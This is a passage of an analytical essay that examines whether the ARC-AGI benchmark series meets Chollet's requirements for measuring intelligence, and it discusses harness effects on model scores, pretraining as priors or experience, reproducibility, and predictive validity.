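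The foundation showed that a public score means little by releasing software that gets 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves. In another experiment, researchers built harnesses while looking at only three public games. A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The model was the same throughout, so the gain came from what the researchers had put into the harness.

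Some evidence suggests that the private games differ from the public ones, as the designers intended. ARC Prize reports that one competition entrant found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard score, though this is only one entrant's experience.

To keep the games distinct from each other, the designers also used a test based on program length. They compared a single program that solves two games with two separate programs placed end to end. If the single program was at least 50% shorter, they considered the games too similar:

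length of joint program ≤ (length of program 1 + length of program 2) / 2

This test is more lenient than it looks. Suppose the shortest solution to each of two games is 400 long. The games fail the test only if one program of length 400 or less solves both. But any program that solves both also solves the first, so it can't be shorter than 400. With the shortest possible programs, the test therefore rejects two games only when solving the second requires no additional code. Real programs contain some unnecessary code, so in practice the test will reject a few more pairs. It can filter out near-duplicates, but passing it is weak evidence of novelty.

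It also compares the games only with each other, whereas requirement 3 is about what developers and their systems have already encountered. A company could still commission thousands of unfamiliar games and train on those, so ARC-AGI-3 makes practice more expensive but not impossible. The official leaderboard bans this kind of special preparation, but the foundation can't easily inspect a company's training data.

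### Does pretraining count as priors or experience?

Chollet's definitions don't fit a pretrained model neatly. His formula counts whatever a system's initial state contributes as priors, and a language model's weights are already in place when it attempts its first ARC puzzle.

Requirement 4 suggests a different answer. It refers to the experience a system draws on during training, and it forbids using unlimited data to raise performance. Pretraining is a form of training that uses a vast amount of data. Elsewhere in the paper, Chollet also named knowledge from pretraining as one way developers can game benchmarks made up of many known tasks.

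On the first reading, prior knowledge lowers the intelligence score twice. It adds to the denominator, and it also reduces the numerator, because the full formula uses a developer-aware version of generalization difficulty:

H(test-time solution | training-time solution, initial system) / H(test-time solution)

H is the length of the shortest program, as before. If the initial system already contains most of the solution, it has little left to find. Ignoring small constants, generalization difficulty is at most 1 minus priors.

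Suppose a pretrained model's weights supply 0.8 of a solution and the demonstrations supply 0.2. The task's generalization difficulty for that model is at most 0.2, so even with perfect skill the model scores at most (1 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2. A learner that starts with 0.2 and gets 0.8 from the demonstrations could score up to (1 × 0.8) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.8.

The second reading can put a system that needs a lot of data at an even greater disadvantage. Priors can't exceed 1, but experience has no upper limit, because information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

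ARC-AGI measures neither priors nor experience, so what we should conclude from a high score depends on whether we count a model's pretraining as priors or as experience. If it counts as priors, the model has solved unfamiliar puzzles from a few demonstrations, but its extra priors make comparison with people unfair. One could still compare two models with similar pretraining. If it counts as experience, the benchmark has failed requirement 4, because it limits practice only within each puzzle. The high score may then reflect skill gained through extensive practice, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

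A model's training can include both priors and practice. Knowledge from general text can reasonably be called priors, since nobody included it to prepare for the test. Training on a million imitation ARC puzzles is practice, even if the developer finishes it before the official test begins. It would help if developers reported the two separately, so that at least the amount of practice could be compared across systems.

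A defender of pretrained models might reply that evolution pretrained humans too. Chollet argues that evolution passes information from the environment into genes very slowly, and only about features that stay stable over long periods, so people can't be born with vast amounts of specifically human knowledge. This is a good reason to think that humans are born with a smaller head start than pretrained models have, but it doesn't account for what adults have learned by the time they attempt a puzzle.

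### Generalization difficulty without a number

Under requirement 3, a benchmark should also specify how much generalization it demands. Chollet illustrated this with points on a number line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labeled "false" and 0.15 is labeled "true". One of the simplest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero". The correct label for the test point, −0.1, is "true", so this rule fails. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The more the simple rule has to change, the higher the generalization difficulty.

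ARC-AGI has never had a figure for the generalization difficulty of its tasks. Chollet hoped to compare estimates based on human performance with an approximation of his formal measure, and accepted that a lack of correlation would count against the measure.

Human solving time, which rose about tenfold from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, is a rough measure of generalization difficulty. *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* notes that the designers meant the second version to be harder for people as well as for AI. But a puzzle can also take longer because it has more steps or more cells to fill in. Chollet distinguished generalization difficulty from the effort needed to construct a solution, and solving time seems to measure that effort more closely.

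Generalization difficulty also depends on the test-taker. A puzzle requires less developer-aware generalization from a model that has trained on thousands like it, while the time an untrained person needs stays the same. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 may therefore have required less and less generalization from AI systems as synthetic puzzles became common, even though the tasks didn't change. Vakde adds that every concept in ARC's evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. If so, test puzzles are new mostly in how they combine those concepts, and a solver trained on the public set faces less novelty than Chollet's label of "broad generalization" suggests.

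### Altered games and a teacher program

Chollet suggested two other designs in 2019. One starts with an existing game. Developers train a system on it, and an independent arbiter then produces several altered versions that the developers have never seen. The arbiter must change the rules, not just add levels, so that the simplest program that plays the original perfectly no longer plays the altered version perfectly. The score is the amount of experience the system needs to reach a set skill level in each version, adjusted for generalization difficulty and averaged over many starting games.

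For example, a test might require a system trained on Dota 2 to learn League of Legends, a game in the same genre. A weaker test would train the system on 16 Dota 2 characters and then have it play new ones. Strong human players can often use a new character well on their first try.

This design controls for practice better than ARC-AGI-1 because it specifies what the system practised and measures the additional experience directly. But Chollet's example would no longer work for a language model, which has probably been trained on a lot of text about League of Legends. The arbiter would have to invent the altered games and replace them after use.

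Chollet also suggested a "teacher" program that keeps generating tasks for the systems it tests, which he called students. The teacher would look for tasks that are new and challenging to a particular student but still solvable. It would change as the students improved and draw on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, so that nobody could reverse-engineer a fixed generator.

A teacher program is in tension with requirement 4, which is to avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new data at will, because the program would generate such data. It could still work if its new tasks kept differing in substance from its old ones, since practice on the old ones would then help only a little. But developers with a copy of the program could train against it for as long as they liked, and the test would become another way to mass-produce practice puzzles. Tailoring tasks to each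 student also makes scores harder to compare, because two systems might never face the same test.

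## Whether scores can be reproduced and what they predict

Chollet's first two requirements are validity (scores predict performance outside the test) and reliability (independent evaluations agree). A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a bathroom scale gives consistent readings, but they don't measure intelligence. An unreliable test can't predict much, because its scores depend on who runs it.

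### One model, two scores

The best verified AI score on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose from 0.51% at the March 2026 launch to 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the lead (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and announced that it would report results from both from then on. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model select notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the company's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarize a long session when it outgrows the available space (compaction).

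| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not named) |

Faisal gives the figures for the three later models, except Fable's 97.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. That list has one score per model and no mention of the harness. The 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since it is well above Fable's standard score.

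The harness affects the models' ranking on ARC-AGI-3 as well as their scores. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about two points in the other column. Fable's lead over Argon shrinks from 31 points to less than one.

Standard scores also depend on the reasoning effort the evaluator sets. GPT-6 Astra's rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum, while its adapter scores over the same range stayed between 98.4% and 99.9%. On the standard harness, the maximum-effort run cost $26,098 and the medium one $48,090, because Astra needed fewer moves at maximum effort.

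ARC Prize promises a "reliable and reproducible signal" in its testing policy, but it runs each test only once, so nobody can say how much a score would vary between runs. With the adapter, Astra did slightly better at high effort than at maximum, which may be due to chance, though a gap of 30 points almost certainly isn't. The policy also caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all these Astra runs exceeded that limit.

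Outsiders can't repeat the official test because ARC Prize keeps the games secret, in keeping with requirement 3. It publishes its testing software and a replay of each run, and three academics review its methods but not individual results. Outsiders can run the software on the public games, but it is unclear how closely those scores should match the official ones. The testing policy describes the public games as harder, while *ARC-AGI-3* says the private ones are. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better. When ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a gap of up to 15 points between the two sets, compared with three points on ARC-AGI-2.

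### OpenAI's complaint

The second harness followed a dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that two features of the official harness made the model look much worse than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

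OpenAI then preserved the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games, so the two figures don't show which model is better. The rise from 13.3% to 38.3% is much better evidence of the effect of OpenAI's changes, because the model and the games stayed the same.

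According to OpenAI's summary, ARC Prize used a bare, common harness because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and comparisons between companies fairer. The Decoder adds that the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build a system for a particular task.

But using the same harness for every model can still favour some of them. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them under unfamiliar conditions. The handicap seems to differ between models. Changing the harness adds about 48 points to Argon's score, 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's and 16 to Fable's, though Fable also had the least room to improve.

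Chollet conceded much of this. In his reply, which The Decoder reported, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he allowed general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers. Different companies would then use different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue" but found acceptable if evaluators reported the settings and the cost.

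### Does the harness belong to the system?

If the harness is part of the system, GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter (100%) and GPT-6.2 Astra without it (70.3%) are two different systems. Their scores then don't contradict each other, and the benchmark is reliable as long as each score can be reproduced. If the harness is instead knowledge that developers have added, it counts as a prior in Chollet's formula, and the extra 30 points are partly the developers' achievement.

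Chollet's rule avoids this choice because it depends on what the harness contains. The provider adapter stores reasoning that the model produced during the game, so it adds no knowledge about the games. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their plans from one move to the next. Requirement 6 is that the benchmark be fair to both humans and machines, so the adapter score is the better one to compare with theirs. The standard score still shows how well a model does with only its own notes.

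Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, is harder to classify. It has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and plan its moves inside the program. On the public games, Schema scored about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. When a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score, which raised the results a little.

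Schema comes with no rules for any particular game, but it gives the model a method for discovering them, and ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test whether a system can do that by itself. By Chollet's reasoning, some of the credit should go to the people who designed the method. Researchers built that method into the harness in July. In September, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra was doing something similar on its own, with far simpler harnesses. It wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

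Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a case that fits Chollet's rule more easily. The harness was a minimal toolkit that developers already use in ordinary products, so its score is hard to attribute to special preparation for the games.

The prize competition avoids the problem because entrants submit a model and harness together and are scored on the combination. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed. Memory also mattered in the competition, where Alexis Fox and co-authors won the top paper award for giving a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

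### What a score is supposed to predict

In 2019, Chollet proposed two ways to establish ARC's validity. Researchers could run large statistical studies on people, as psychologists do for IQ tests. Once AI systems could solve the puzzles, researchers could also study how well the systems' scores predicted their usefulness at real tasks. He expected that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from just a few examples of each. He warned that his claims might "prove fully incorrect", and compared them with the computer scientist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in chess would lead to progress in broad cognitive abilities.

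AI systems are now good enough for the second kind of study. ARC Prize's list of results shows GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Researchers would need to test many models on ARC-AGI under the same conditions and separately measure how well each does at real work. They would then check whether ARC-AGI scores improve on predictions from other benchmarks or from the models' release dates. Without this check, a correlation would mean little, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

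Even a strong correlation between two tests from the same designers leaves room for large mistakes about individual models. The list gives both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 scores for 19 models, and the correlation between the models' rankings on the two tests is about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. Yet GPT-5.6 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4.7 on ARC-AGI-2 (92.5% against 61.4%) and lower on ARC-AGI-3 (7.78% against 10.05%). Some of the mismatch may come from the harnesses, which the list doesn't identify.

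ARC Prize argues mostly from history that the benchmark has predictive value. ARC Prize (2025) claims that ARC-AGI "pinpointed" the arrival in 2024 of reasoning systems, models that work through a problem at length before answering. This counts in the benchmark's favour, since models without that ability continued to do badly on ARC-AGI-1 long afterwards. But it is one episode, chosen in hindsight, and it shows that the test registered a change in AI as it happened, which is easier than predicting what a given model will be able to do.

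ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* instead argues that the games resemble real-world tasks, since both require AI agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan and adapt. This resemblance is a good reason to look for a correlation between scores and real-world performance, but it doesn't show that one exists, since chess also requires planning and Newell's hope for it still failed.

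### A low scorer that solved a famous problem

GPT-5.6 Sol's result is the hardest to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3 being a valid test of general intelligence. OpenAI points out that the model scored 7.8% although it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks.

The harness explains some of the low score, but the model's score of 38.3% with better memory is still unremarkable. A defender of ARC-AGI could reply that models train on a lot of mathematics. A model searching for a proof can also abandon any number of bad ideas without penalty, while ARC-AGI-3 penalizes every wasted move. Chollet's definition allows for a system to be highly skilled in a familiar field and still learn inefficiently in an unfamiliar one.

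This reply works as a defence of the definition, but it limits what the score can predict. If a model can score 7.8% and still do original mathematics, we can't judge from a low score whether a system can do important intellectual work. The score might predict, for example, how quickly a system learns unfamiliar software, which researchers could test.

OpenAI's other examples are games. GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed and beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The second example is better because the game was released after the period that the model's training data covers. But the game is a sequel, and the training data probably included plenty about the original.

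High ARC-AGI scores also don't guarantee good performance on real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which score 98% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, had earlier called that model's ARC results impressive but predicted trouble with open-ended tasks. He thought it would do best where answers can be checked.

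Hong's finding means that a perfect ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show that a model can replace an employee. All six models fell short of the standard, but those with higher scores may have come closer to it, so a correlation is still possible.

The ARC Prize team sees a link between the games and recent mathematics. According to Faisal, it cited OpenAI's proof concerning the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The team thinks this work drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The timing is only weak evidence of a link to ARC-AGI-3 in particular, because many other benchmark scores also rose in 2026, the year when the proofs appeared and scores on the games rose sharply. GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved its conjecture while still failing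 most of the games.

### One narrow format or a broad battery

Even a valid measure of learning in small games would cover only part of general intelligence. ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 has a "tightly bounded scope and format". Its games have fixed goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, which is often not true outside games.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much broader test. It gives equal weight to ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The abilities come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests relate to each other. GPT-5 scored below 60% overall and got zero for storing long-term memories, a gap that a single puzzle format could easily have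 missed.

The case for testing a broad range of abilities is stronger for machines than for people. Psychologists can learn a lot from a short test of abstract puzzles because human abilities tend to be correlated, so a person who does well on the puzzles will probably do better than average at arithmetic and vocabulary. In a machine, one ability can be much stronger than another, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

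However, a broad battery gives up some of what Chollet wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for knowledge, which developers can supply through training data, and many of the tests they draw on are public. A high total could therefore come from training on similar material rather than from intelligence in Chollet's sense. The equal weights also need justification. The battery is clearly better than ARC-AGI for measuring the breadth of a system's abilities, but it is less useful for measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, because much of the total score comes from what the system already knows.

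### Replacing each beaten version

ARC Prize replaces each version of the benchmark once AI systems do well on it, and a critic can object that this makes the test impossible to pass. Because the designers look for tasks that people can do and current AI can't, every new version starts with a large gap between human and AI scores. That gap shows that such tasks exist, but not how common or important they are.

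ARC Prize replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, passing one version shows that one part of the gap has closed. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard when Astra nearly got one. It also makes new versions because companies' models gradually become exposed to the semi-private tasks.

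This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, and it has a possible end. If designers searched hard and could no longer find tasks that people learn more efficiently than AI, the gap would have closed as far as anyone could tell. But a series that keeps changing gives no fixed scale for progress, so a score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3 can hardly be compared with 30% on ARC-AGI-1.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, may be harder to reconcile with Chollet's requirements. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and aim it at the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. Evaluators will need a reliable way to recognize a new idea, which is much harder than counting moves. The human baseline could also be a problem, because far fewer people can invent something on demand than can work out the rules of a small game in a few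 minutes. ARC Prize will have to keep the inventions small or compare AI with a more select group of people.
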